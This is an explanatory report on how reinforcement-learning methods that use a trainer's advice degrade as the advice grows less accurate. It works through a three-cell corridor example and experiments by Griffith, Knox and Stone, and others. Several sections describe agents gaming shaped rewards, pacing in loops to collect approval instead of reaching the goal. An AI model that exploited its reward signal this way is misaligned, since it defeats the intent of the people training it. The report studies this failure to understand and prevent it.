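# How methods for using human advice in reinforcement learning degrade as the advice becomes less accurate

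## Learning from rewards and from a trainer who makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer, who may be a person or another program, watches the agent and advises it while it learns. Good advice can shorten the learning considerably, but trainers make mistakes. The methods developed since about 2010 for using advice differ a good deal in how mistakes affect the agent. With some methods the benefit shrinks gradually as the advice gets worse, while others can leave the agent worse off than it would be without advice.

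*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists early work on human rewards, advice and critique among the origins of the technique developers now use to tune large language models. Human judgments define the goal in that technique, whereas in the methods covered here the environment already supplies a reward and the trainer only helps the agent find it sooner. Experimenters can therefore measure the harm from wrong advice by comparing how much of the environment's reward the agent collects with and without the trainer.

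### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

A small example, invented for this report, illustrates the basic terms and will be used again in later sections. A corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, and a goal to the right of cell 3. The state is the cell the agent is in. In every state the agent has two actions, a move left and a move right. A move left from cell 1 hits a wall and leaves the agent in cell 1. After each action the environment returns a reward. The reward is −1 for every move except the move into the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task).

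A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, define it as the probability of selecting each action in every state. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, here 0.9, determines how much less. A reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one move later and as 8.1 if it arrives two moves later.

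The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking that action there. Working backwards from the goal gives the correct Q-values for the best policy. Moving right from cell 3 gives a reward of 10, so its Q-value is 10. Moving right from cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to cell 3, where the best Q-value is 10, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. In the same way, the Q-value of moving right from cell 1 is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. Moving left from cell 2 gives a reward of −1 and leads to cell 1, where the best Q-value is 6.2, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58.

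| Cell | Q-value of moving right | Q-value of moving left | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 4.58 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.58 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.2 | 10 |

The best policy is to move right everywhere. In cell 2 the better move leads by 3.42.

At the start the agent knows none of these numbers. In Q-learning, a common algorithm and the basis of several of the experiments below, the agent corrects one Q-value after every move:

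Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the new state, γ the discount factor, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action and the agent's previous estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

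Learning this way is slow when reward is rare. The agent must first reach the goal by chance. The 10 it earns there changes only the Q-value of the last move, and the agent has to pass through again before the 10 affects the Q-value of the move before that. An agent that moves at random from cell 1 needs 12 moves on average to get out of the three-cell corridor. In a corridor of 100 cells it needs 10,100, although the direct route takes 100, and until it gets out, every move earns −1, whether good or bad. Kaufmann and colleagues give such sparse signals of success as one reason designers reshape rewards. Najar and Chetouani note that free exploration can be dangerous as well as slow. A trainer who comments on the agent's moves gives it something to learn from immediately.

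### Labels and suggested actions

The trainer can either label the action just taken as "right" or "wrong" or suggest an action to take. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a trainer can judge an action by seeing how it turned out, but must usually know the answer beforehand to suggest one. A suggestion gives the agent more information. A label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and an agent with five actions that is told "wrong" still has four left to try. A suggestion carries up to log₂(n) bits when there are n actions, which is three bits for eight actions.

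For this reason, the same accuracy figure means different things for labels and suggestions. A trainer who labels actions by tossing a coin is correct 50% of the time. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same group, uses a simulated driving task in which a car has five possible actions: accelerate, slow down, turn left, turn right or do nothing. A trainer who suggests one of these at random picks the best one 20% of the time, if only one is best. Accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than chance for labels, but two and a half times the chance rate for suggestions in this task. Labels that are always wrong are as informative as labels that are always correct, if the agent knows to invert them, whereas a suggestion that is always wrong only rules out one of the five actions.

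This difference is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. Bignold and colleagues tested simulated trainers on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. They gave "realistic" trainers the accuracy that people had shown in a trial, which was 94.87% for suggested actions and 48.47% for labels. For "pessimistic" trainers, they halved both these figures and how often the trainer gave advice. The halved suggestions are mediocre but still better than blind guessing, since they are correct 47% of the time and a random choice among the three actions would be correct 33% of the time. The halved labels are actively misleading because they are correct only 24% of the time.

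The corridor has only two actions, so disapproving of one amounts to suggesting the other, and chance accuracy is 50% for both forms of advice.

### Consistency, likelihood and the simulated trainer

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes a trainer by two probabilities. Consistency, C, is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Labels are always correct when C is 1, uninformative when it is 0.5, and always inverted when it is 0. Likelihood, L, is the probability that the trainer labels a given action.

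Three settings from their experiments show how L and C interact. Over 1,000 actions, a trainer with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8 gives about 500 labels, of which 100 are wrong. A second, with L = 0.1 and C = 1, gives 100 labels, all correct. A third, with L = 1 and C = 0.55, labels all 1,000 actions and gets 450 wrong. The second and third trainers both give 100 more correct labels than wrong ones, but the agent receives 450 wrong labels from the third and none from the second.

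Experimenters can't control a person's error rate, so most experiments use a simulated trainer: a program that has the correct answers, gives a label with probability L and flips it with probability 1 − C. Griffith and colleagues marked the best action by hand in every state of two small video games, Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger on a 4 × 4 grid. Where several actions were equally good, they added a small penalty to all but one so that each state had a single best action. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) found that one rule is enough for Mountain Car: the trainer approves of any action that accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving. They built 36 trainers from this rule, with accuracy and frequency of advice each ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 20, and repeated the experiment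 100 times with each trainer. The agent in their test added the labels directly to its reward. Its performance fell most when accuracy dropped to 40%, the highest accuracy they tested at which wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

One simplification in random flipping is that "right" and "wrong" verdicts are equally likely to be flipped. The claim that 50% accuracy is chance depends on this. Suppose an agent picks at random among five actions, one of which is best, and a trainer calls every action "wrong". The trainer's verdicts are then 80% accurate, but the agent learns nothing from them.

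Griffith and colleagues also simplify by assuming that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise corrupts each label independently on its way to the agent. Independent errors average out. At C = 0.8, five labels on the same action have a correct majority 94% of the time, and with enough labels the agent can find the right answer for any C other than 0.5, as long as it knows whether C is above or below 0.5. But a trainer who misunderstands a situation makes the same mistake there every time, and more labels only reinforce it. Gaps in knowledge, preconceptions and slow reactions, which Bignold and colleagues list among the traits of human advisers, can all produce systematic mistakes like this. An agent can also turn a single mistake into a repeated one if it stores wrong advice and reuses it each time it visits the same state.

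In the corridor the trainer's mistake is to approve of moving left in cell 2. It may be a slip that happens once, or a misconception that returns at every visit. (Since "right" is also a direction here, the corridor's trainer will approve and disapprove.)

### How to tell whether advice did harm

This section compares each method with a no-advice baseline, which is the same learning algorithm on the same task without a trainer. A method's break-even accuracy is the advice accuracy below which it does worse than this baseline. A method degrades gracefully if its advantage over the baseline shrinks gradually as accuracy falls, and if the agent performs close to the baseline once the advice is worthless.

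Advice can need to be far more accurate than chance before it helps. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) had a simulated robot learn to clean a table with seven possible actions, while a program that had already learned the task suggested actions with a probability of 0.25. Choosing one of the seven actions at random would be right about 14% of the time. With 80% accurate advice, however, the robot did only about as well as it did alone, and it needed 95% accuracy to come close to the results of flawless advice. This is largely because a wrong action in this task often puts the robot in a state from which it cannot finish, so it receives a penalty of 1 and has to start again. When one error loses more than one good suggestion gains, advice helps only if good suggestions greatly outnumber bad ones. The break-even accuracy therefore depends on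 the method, the task and the rate of advice, and a figure from one experiment does not carry over to the next.

"Worse than the baseline" can also mean two things. The agent may lose reward while it learns but still arrive at the best policy, or it may settle permanently on a worse one. The corridor shows the difference. If the agent in cell 2 follows the mistaken approval once and then acts perfectly, it gets 4.58 instead of 8, a loss of 3.42. If it learns to always move left in cell 2 and right in cell 1, it shuttles between the two cells and never reaches the goal. It then receives a reward of −1 on every move, and the discounted sum of those rewards is −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10.

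Published scores often combine the reward lost during learning with the effect of a worse final policy. Griffith and colleagues add up the reward over 300 episodes and express it relative to the baseline, so a negative score means the agent earned less over those episodes than it would have alone. This score cannot show whether the agent would have caught up by episode 3,000. Learning curves, which plot reward episode by episode, make the two effects easier to distinguish. A curve that starts low and climbs to the baseline indicates reward lost along the way, whereas one that flattens out below the baseline suggests a worse final policy, though the agent might still reach the baseline with more training.

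### Four ways of using labels

The four methods at issue differ in where the advice enters.

- Reward shaping converts each label into a number and adds it to the reward from which the agent learns.
- Action biasing adds such numbers to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action.
- Control sharing lets the stored advice choose the action outright with some probability.
- Policy shaping treats labels as uncertain evidence about which action is best and combines that evidence with the agent's own policy.

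So in the corridor, only reward shaping counts the mistaken approval in the figures of 8 and 4.58. With the other three methods, the approval can send the agent left, but the agent still computes its Q-values from the environment's reward alone.

The literature uses the term "policy shaping" loosely. Cruz and colleagues use it for an agent that carries out a trainer's suggested action, and Bignold and colleagues describe Advise, the original policy shaping algorithm, as asking the trainer to recommend actions. But in the 2013 paper that introduced Advise, the agent receives only "right" and "wrong" labels. This difference affects how to interpret the results, because a suggestion among five actions that is correct 55% of the time is much more useful than a label with the same accuracy, which is close to worthless.

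## Reward shaping: adding the trainer's labels to the reward

Reward shaping is the most common way of using a trainer's labels, according to Griffith and colleagues, and it leaves the learning algorithm itself alone. Only the reward changes:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B(s, a) · H(s, a)

R is the environment's reward. H is a table in which the agent stores the trainer's labels as numbers: r_h if the trainer called action a "right" in state s, −r_h if the trainer called it "wrong", and 0 if the trainer gave no label. B is the influence weight. In the version that Griffith and colleagues tested, B rises by 1 each time the trainer labels a in s, and falls by 0.001 on all other time steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) describes a variant with a single weight, β, which shrinks by a fixed factor after each episode. In that variant, H is a statistical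 model fitted to the trainer's signals, so it also supplies values for actions the trainer never commented on.

The agent looks up H every time it takes the action, so one label can change the reward many times. Repeated labels also raise B. After three approvals of the same action, B is close to 3, so a label value of 1 changes the reward by about 3.

### One wrong label in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor already has the correct Q-values when the trainer arrives and gives a single label, the mistaken approval of moving left in cell 2. Let r_h be 4, B a constant 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The agent makes this move now and then while exploring. It now earns −1 + 4 = 3 instead of −1, and the Q-learning rule gives

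Q(2, left) ← 4.58 + 0.5 [ 3 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 4.58 ] = 6.58

Moving right still has a Q-value of 8, so the agent still usually moves right. But the Q-table now includes the label's effect, and the next two times the agent moves left, that action's Q-value rises to 7.58 and then 8.08. From then on, the agent prefers to move left.

Up to this point the error has affected only one Q-value, because the update for cell 1 uses the highest Q-value in cell 2, which had stayed at 8. Once that value reaches 8.08, the Q-value of moving right from cell 1 starts to rise above 6.2. Moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so this increase in turn raises the Q-value of moving left. The two Q-values settle at about 11.1 for moving left from cell 2 and 8.9 for moving right from cell 1. The environment's own reward for moving back and forth between the two cells for ever is still −10.

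If the agent added the label to the reward once and did not store it, the first update would be the same, but every later move to the left would halve the error in the estimated value, which would fall from 6.58 to 5.58, then 5.08, and so on. The error from a slip therefore fades if the agent does not store labels, but the error from a misconception persists, because a trainer who approves of the move at every visit has the same effect as a stored label.

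### When pacing beats the goal

Correct labels make this trap worse. Suppose the trainer approves of every move to the right and disapproves of every move to the left, apart from the mistaken approval in cell 2. With B at 1, each step of pacing between cells 1 and 2 now earns r_h − 1. Starting from cell 2, the two behaviours are worth

- pacing for ever: (r_h − 1) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 r_h − 10
- going to the goal: (r_h − 1) + 0.9 (10 + r_h) = 8 + 1.9 r_h

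Pacing is worth more once 8.1 r_h exceeds 18, that is, once r_h exceeds about 2.2.

| Label value r_h | Going to the goal from cell 2 | Pacing between cells 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −10 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 20 |

With the mistaken approval as the only label, the threshold was 3.42, the difference in value between the better move and the worse one. The correct approval in cell 1 lowers the threshold because it rewards the agent for returning to cell 2. At r_h = 3, the agent gets a higher return by turning back even in cell 3, one move from the goal. Turning back brings a penalty of 1 and a disapproval worth −3, but the pacing that follows is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the total is 14, compared with 13 for entering the goal.

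An agent that paces in this way has learned correctly, because pacing is the optimal policy for R′. More training or a better algorithm only makes the agent find this policy more reliably.

### Loops that need no mistake

The trainer in the corridor can create a loop without making any mistakes. If the trainer approves of every move to the right and says nothing about moves to the left, the agent in cell 3 can step left for a reward of −1, then collect another approval by stepping back. Once r_h exceeds about 5.4, repeating this forever is worth more than entering the goal.

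In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a 20 × 20 grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They added 1 directly to the reward for every move right or down, which is sound advice. The agent took longer and longer to reach the goal as training went on because, with a discount factor of 0.99, stepping right and left for ever gives a return of about 50, whereas the direct route gives about 33.

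People also give rewards that add up to a positive total over a round trip. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. They responded to single moves on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Six of the moves formed a round trip, and 36 of the 39 participants gave those six a positive total. The average total was 1.20. Seventeen participants rewarded almost any step along the path, even one away from the door, so a dog could have maximised its reward by walking back and forth. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but 24 of them still rewarded the round trip on the last day.

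Ho and colleagues scripted the dogs' movements, so these results concern what people reward, not what an agent would have learned from it. They conclude that people mean praise as a comment on the action and don't expect the learner to treat it as reward to accumulate. Reward shaping does treat labels that way, since it adds them to the reward the agent maximizes. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later took up the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

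Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports the same tendency among people who trained real learning agents. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total. Knox and Stone also built models of 19 trainers' rewards in Mountain Car and had agents learn from these models. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. These agents received no reward from the environment that could draw them out of loops, so the result probably overstates the danger for an agent that adds labels to a task reward. The discount factor matters in both cases, however, because an agent gains from repeating a loop only through future rewards.

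How an episode ends also matters. An agent with many approvals ahead of it has reason to avoid the goal in the corridor, because reaching it ends the approvals. If the agent instead returned to cell 1 after reaching the goal and kept earning approval, going through the goal would beat pacing at any label value, since both would earn approval on every move but only the route through the goal would also earn the 10. Knox and Stone (2014) tried this remedy with human rewards and found that making simple tasks continue after the goal reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. Knox and Stone's *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* reports that, in further tests, positive human reward caused trouble even in continuing tasks when the agent updated its values more often for states near its current position than for distant ones.

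### The loops in Frogger and Pac-Man

When Griffith and colleagues compared reward shaping with the other three methods, they tried label values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the one that worked best with frequent, flawless labels. For reward shaping, this was 100 in Pac-Man. In Frogger, they had to use 1 because any value above that could trap the agent in an endless loop.

That number is very small for a game where crossing the road earns 500, but the rewards in Frogger make it plausible. Each time step carries a penalty of 1. If the agent finds a loop in which every move has a stored approval, a label value of 1 with B at 1 cancels that penalty. With a label value of 10, the agent gains 9 per move, which adds up to a discounted total of 900 if the loop continues forever at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. Even a label value of 1 could in principle make the loop rewarding, because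 B grows when the trainer repeats a label.

The loops appeared when labels were inconsistent or infrequent. Infrequent labels can cause loops even when they are correct, because they leave many moves unlabeled. The agent may then have a stored approval for a step forward but no stored disapproval for the step back, as with the silent trainer in the corridor. A trainer who labels every move correctly would also disapprove of the step back.

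In Pac-Man the agent oscillated between neighbouring cells until the ghost came close and drove it away. Griffith and colleagues call reward shaping's results misleading because the ghost kept breaking this loop, and they left the method out of their next experiment, on how the label value affects learning. In the comparison of all four methods, reward shaping's scores at each error rate therefore partly reflect the ghost in one game and an unusually cautious label value in the other. Without the ghost, the same agent could do much worse in Pac-Man.

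### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of extra reward that cannot create profitable loops. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Their theorem has two parts. An extra reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal, whatever numbers the designer picks. And if an extra reward does not have this form, there is some task in which it does change the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to a fuller account of which changes to a reward preserve optimal policies.

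Suppose the designer wrongly believes that cell 1 is the best place in the corridor, and gives it a potential of 20 and every other cell 0. Moving from cell 2 to cell 1 now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20, which is discounted to −18 because it comes one move later. The two amounts cancel on every round trip, so pacing from cell 2 is still worth −10 and going to the goal is still worth 8.

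The same cancellation happens on every path. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the discount factor makes the two amounts equal. Only the starting state's potential is left, so the bonuses along any path from s add up to −Φ(s). Every action in s loses this same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change. In tasks that end, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero. If the goal in the corridor had a potential of −30 and the cells had 0, entering it from cell 3 would be worth 10 − 27 = −17, which is worse than pacing at −10.

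Within these limits, a bad potential can still slow learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list slower convergence and wasted exploration as possible harms, and add that the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. A good potential helps a great deal. If the designer uses the correct values of the cells (6.2, 8 and 10) as potentials, every move to the right has a total reward of exactly 0 and every move to the left has a negative one. The agent can then identify the better move from the immediate reward alone.

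Right/wrong labels don't satisfy the condition. The bonuses from cell 2 would have to add up to the same amount on every path, but with the mistaken approval they add up to 1.9 r_h on the way to the goal and 10 r_h for pacing. Even flawless labels violate the condition in the corridor, although Griffith and colleagues attribute the violation to labels that disagree with the optimal policy. With flawless labels, going straight to the goal from cell 2 earns 1.9 r_h, while going left first and then to the goal earns 1.439 r_h. This difference does no harm because it favours the better move. The theorem guarantees only that a violation is harmful in some task, so an agent that has lost the condition's protection won't necessarily go wrong.

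### Turning advice into a potential

A trainer watching an agent can comment on its actions much more easily than assign a number to every state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) took a step towards using such comments by extending potentials from states to pairs of a state and an action. But these potentials are hard to set by hand. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who tries to encourage one action by setting its potential to 1 and all others to 0. When the agent takes that action, it gives up a potential of 1 and gets 0 in return, so the expert has attached a penalty of 1 to the action.

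Their solution was to let the agent learn the potential. Let A(s, a) be the trainer's advice, in the form of any reward at all. Alongside its Q-values the agent learns a second table Φ, using the advice with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η [ −A(s, a) + γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here η is a learning rate and a′ is the agent's next action. The extra reward is γ times the updated potential of the next pair, minus the previous potential of the current pair. When Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −A + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. The extra reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals A on average, so the agent receives the trainer's advice as intended. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the optimal policy cannot change if Φ starts at zero.

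In their 20 × 20 grid, the agent with the learned potential found the goal faster than the no-advice baseline, while the same advice added directly misled the agent. They also tested the method on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps. The trainer rewarded pushes in the direction the pole was leaning. At the end of training, the agent balanced the pole for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 5,115 without advice. It also did well with the advice added directly, averaging 9,511 steps, because an agent can succeed at cart-pole by going round in a loop. The advice was good in both tasks, so these results don't show how the method performs with less accurate advice.

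*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) identifies an error in the proof. The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current potential, Φ_t, not the initial potential, Φ_0. The original derivation holds only for the first action the agent takes, so starting Φ at zero doesn't guarantee the right policy after that. To recover the right policy, the agent must add Φ_t back to its Q-values whenever it chooses an action.

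In the corridor, with the same labels as before, the potential in cell 2 settles at −10 r_h for pacing and −1.9 r_h for going to the goal. Subtracting these from the true values of −10 and 8 gives 10 r_h − 10 and 8 + 1.9 r_h. These are the same values as when the labels were added directly to the reward, so the threshold is again 2.2. The agent in the 20 × 20 grid may have avoided this problem because it found the goal before its potentials had settled, but neither paper tests this.

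Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a 2 × 2 grid, where a bad trainer gave 1 for each move away from the goal and the environment gave 1 for reaching it. Over 50 runs, the agent using the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. With Φ_t added back, it did converge. However, the corrected method made the agent learn more slowly with good advice than with none. Praise makes the potential more and more negative, so the amount the agent adds back when it chooses an action is more negative than the amount it used earlier to compute the reward. For a while, this counts against the action the trainer praised. Behboudian and colleagues therefore stopped changing the reward and proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping, which uses the advice only in choosing actions and gradually phases it out.

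### What fading repairs

An agent can also keep the simple formula and let B fall to zero. R′ then becomes equal to R, so pacing eventually stops being optimal and the agent can learn the right policy with enough further exploration. A wrong label therefore does no permanent harm if the trainer stops giving it. In the scheme of Griffith and colleagues, B rises by 1 with each label and falls by only 0.001 per time step. An agent pacing between two cells makes each of the two moves every other step. If the trainer approves a move more than about once in every 500 times the agent makes it, B rises faster than it falls, and pacing becomes more attractive.

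The old labels still affect the Q-values after B reaches zero. If an agent in the corridor has completely learned the shaped values at r_h = 3 and the labels are then removed all at once, its Q-values in cell 2 are 20 for moving left and 14.6 for moving right. The correct values are 4.58 and 8, so both Q-values are too high and they are in the wrong order. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no exploration, an agent that starts in cell 2 moves back and forth for eight moves, reaches cell 3 on the ninth, turns back because the value of turning back is also too high, and enters the goal on the fifteenth. An agent that moved at random would need ten moves on average. A larger task has more inflated Q-values, and the agent corrects each one only by taking that action again.

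Gradual fading gives the agent time to correct some of these values before the labels are gone, but it also keeps the loop rewarding for longer. At r_h = 3, with B starting at 1 and falling by 0.001 per step, pacing remains optimal for about 260 steps. Knox and Stone also faded the influence of human reward in this method, and observed that techniques did worse the more they altered the Q-value updates.

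## Action biasing and control sharing: letting advice steer choices but not values

Action biasing and control sharing use the same table of labels H and influence weight B as reward shaping, but the agent consults H and B only when it chooses an action. Neither method changes the reward or the Q-learning update.

With action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + B(s, a) · H(s, a)

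With control sharing, the agent has probability min(B, 1) of taking the trainer's favourite action, the one with the highest H(s, a). Otherwise it chooses as it would without a trainer.

Action biasing and control sharing both come from *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), which compared eight ways of giving a reinforcement learner a model of a person's approval. Knox and Stone likened these two methods to demonstrations, because the model picks some of the agent's actions and the agent learns from the results.

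The size of a label matters in action biasing because the agent treats B · H as an amount of reward and weighs it against the rewards it expects. In control sharing, only the ranking of the actions matters, so the agent behaves the same way whether a "right" label is worth 1 or 1,000.

### Why the Q-values can recover

Suppose again that the agent in the corridor has the correct Q-values when the trainer mistakenly approves of moving left in cell 2. The agent follows the advice and moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. The Q-values stay correct however long this lasts, because the labels don't change the reward and Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next cell even if the agent then takes the other one. When the advice ends, the agent reaches the goal from cell 2 in two moves, compared with fifteen after reward shaping with a label value of 3.

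Under action biasing, an agent that starts without correct Q-values can still learn them if it keeps trying every action in every state. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2004), in *Heuristically Accelerated Q–Learning*, proposed an algorithm in which the agent adds a heuristic, a rule of thumb from its designer, to its Q-values when it chooses an action. Knox and Stone point out that this is action biasing with a heuristic in place of the trainer's labels. In *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa proved that the Q-values converge to the correct ones under this condition, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and actions that always have the same result in the same state. The usual convergence argument still applies because the heuristic does not appear in the update. The heuristic could only prevent convergence by stopping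 the agent from trying every action, and taking a random action now and then avoids this whatever the heuristic recommends.

Control sharing can temporarily stop the agent from trying other actions in a state. With the settings Griffith and colleagues used, three approvals of one action raise B to about 3, and B takes 2,000 time steps to fall back to 1. Until then, the agent always takes the trainer's preferred action in that state, and it tries another only if that preference changes.

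Correct Q-values do not guarantee good behaviour either. If the mistaken approval gives moving left in cell 2 a permanent bonus of 5, an agent with perfect Q-values still turns back there. If it takes one action in ten at random, it needs about 43 moves on average to reach the goal from cell 2, instead of about 2. So the influence of the advice also has to fade.

Advice affects the Q-values more in SARSA, the learning algorithm that Knox and Stone used, than in Q-learning. Q-learning updates use the best Q-value in the next state, while SARSA updates use the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes there. Following bad advice can therefore lower SARSA's Q-values. This helps in the corridor. Suppose the bias towards moving left starts at 5 and falls by 0.01 per step, and the learning rate is 0.5. The Q-value of moving left in cell 2 drops as the agent moves back and forth, and after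 11 moves the agent heads for the goal. With Q-learning, that Q-value stays at 4.58, so the same bias affects the agent's choices for much longer.

### How large a mistake action biasing lets through

With Q-learning, the agent turns back in cell 2 as long as B · r_h exceeds 3.42, the difference between the Q-values of 8 and 4.58. A bias that starts at 5 and falls by 0.01 per step stays above 3.42 for 158 steps. A bias that starts at 3 has no effect on an agent with correct Q-values, unless the agent chooses actions randomly in proportion to their values.

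The threshold rises with the amount of reward a mistake would lose, so the mistakes that get through action biasing are those that lose little. If moving left from cell 2 gave a reward of −100 instead of −1, its Q-value would be −94.42, and the trainer's approval would have to add more than 102.42 to make the agent do it. In Frogger, where jumping into the water loses 500 and crossing the road earns 500, the two Q-values can differ by almost 1,000. One mistaken approval worth 100 will not make an agent that has learned these values jump into the water.

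This protection works better against slips than against misconceptions. B rises with every label, so a trainer who keeps approving the wrong action will eventually push the bias past any threshold. In the corridor with r_h = 1, this takes four approvals in quick succession. The agent then turns back at every visit, giving the trainer more chances to approve.

Early in learning, the agent has no reliable Q-values to weigh against the advice. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and the agent never explores. As it paces, the Q-value of moving left in cell 2 falls towards −1.9, while the Q-value of moving right stays at 0 because the agent has never tried it. A bias above 1.9 therefore keeps the agent pacing. If the Q-values all start at −10, the lowest possible return in the corridor, pacing leaves them unchanged because −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. Any positive bias then keeps the agent moving left.

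| Q-values when the advice arrives | Bias needed to keep the agent turning back | Steps misled by a bias of 5 that falls by 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | more than 3.42 | 158 |
| All 0 | more than 1.9 | about 310 |
| All −10 | more than 0 | 500 |

Random exploration shortens all three periods, but their order shows that the starting Q-values matter. Knox and Stone found that they also matter when the advice is good. When they started the Q-values too high, at 0 in a task where every move earns a reward of −1, the agent lowered the value of whatever it tried. It mostly tried the advised actions, so these came to look worse than the ones the trainer disliked, and it could correct the error only by taking the disliked actions. They got better results with a low starting value of about −120. The corridor suggests, however, that low starting values also make the effects of bad advice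 last longer.

### A bound on the loss

The 2012 paper by Bianchi and colleagues also puts a limit on what a wrong heuristic can cost. The argument is short. Write ξ for the weight of the heuristic, which has the same role as B. Suppose a is the best action but the agent chooses b. The total for b must then be at least as high as the total for a:

Q(s, a) + ξ H(s, a) ≤ Q(s, b) + ξ H(s, b)

Moving the Q-values to one side gives

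Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≤ ξ [ H(s, b) − H(s, a) ] ≤ ξ (h_max − h_min)

where h_max and h_min are the highest and lowest values the heuristic can take. (The original formula also raises H to a power, taken as 1 here.) With right/wrong labels and the same B for every action, the limit is 2 · B · r_h, which applies when the trainer approves of the bad action and disapproves of the good one.

The inequality limits only the loss from a single choice, although Bianchi and colleagues present it as a guarantee that small errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. In the corridor, a bias of 5 permits a loss of up to 5, and turning back in cell 2 loses 3.42. But the agent repeats this mistake on every second move, and the discounted sum of the losses is 3.42 / (1 − 0.81) = 18, the full difference between going to the goal (8) and pacing forever (−10). If the Q-values are correct, the loss over the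 whole future can be up to 1 / (1 − γ) times the loss per choice. This multiplier is 10 in the corridor and 100 in Griffith and colleagues' experiments, where γ is 0.99.

The inequality also uses the agent's current estimates of the Q-values. When all of them are 0, a bias of 0.1 is enough to send the agent left in cell 2. The estimated loss is then 0, within the bound of 0.1, but the true loss is 3.42. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start of learning, when advice has the most influence.

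Bianchi and colleagues also suggest a way of setting the heuristic that removes the protection from large differences in reward. The agent gives the recommended action a bonus just large enough to win:

H = (highest Q-value in the state) − (Q-value of the recommended action) + η

where η is a small number. In their example, three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the heuristic recommends the first. With η = 0.01, its bonus is 0.21. The bonus grows with the cost of the recommendation, so at full weight the agent follows the heuristic however bad it is, except when it explores. In the corridor, a wrong recommendation in cell 2 would get a bonus of 3.42 + η at every visit.

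For this version, their bound at full weight is (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ) + η, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. In the corridor this is 11 / 0.1 + η, or just over 110. The best and worst possible returns there differ by only 20, so every policy satisfies the bound. This is true in general, because the returns of any two policies can differ by at most (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

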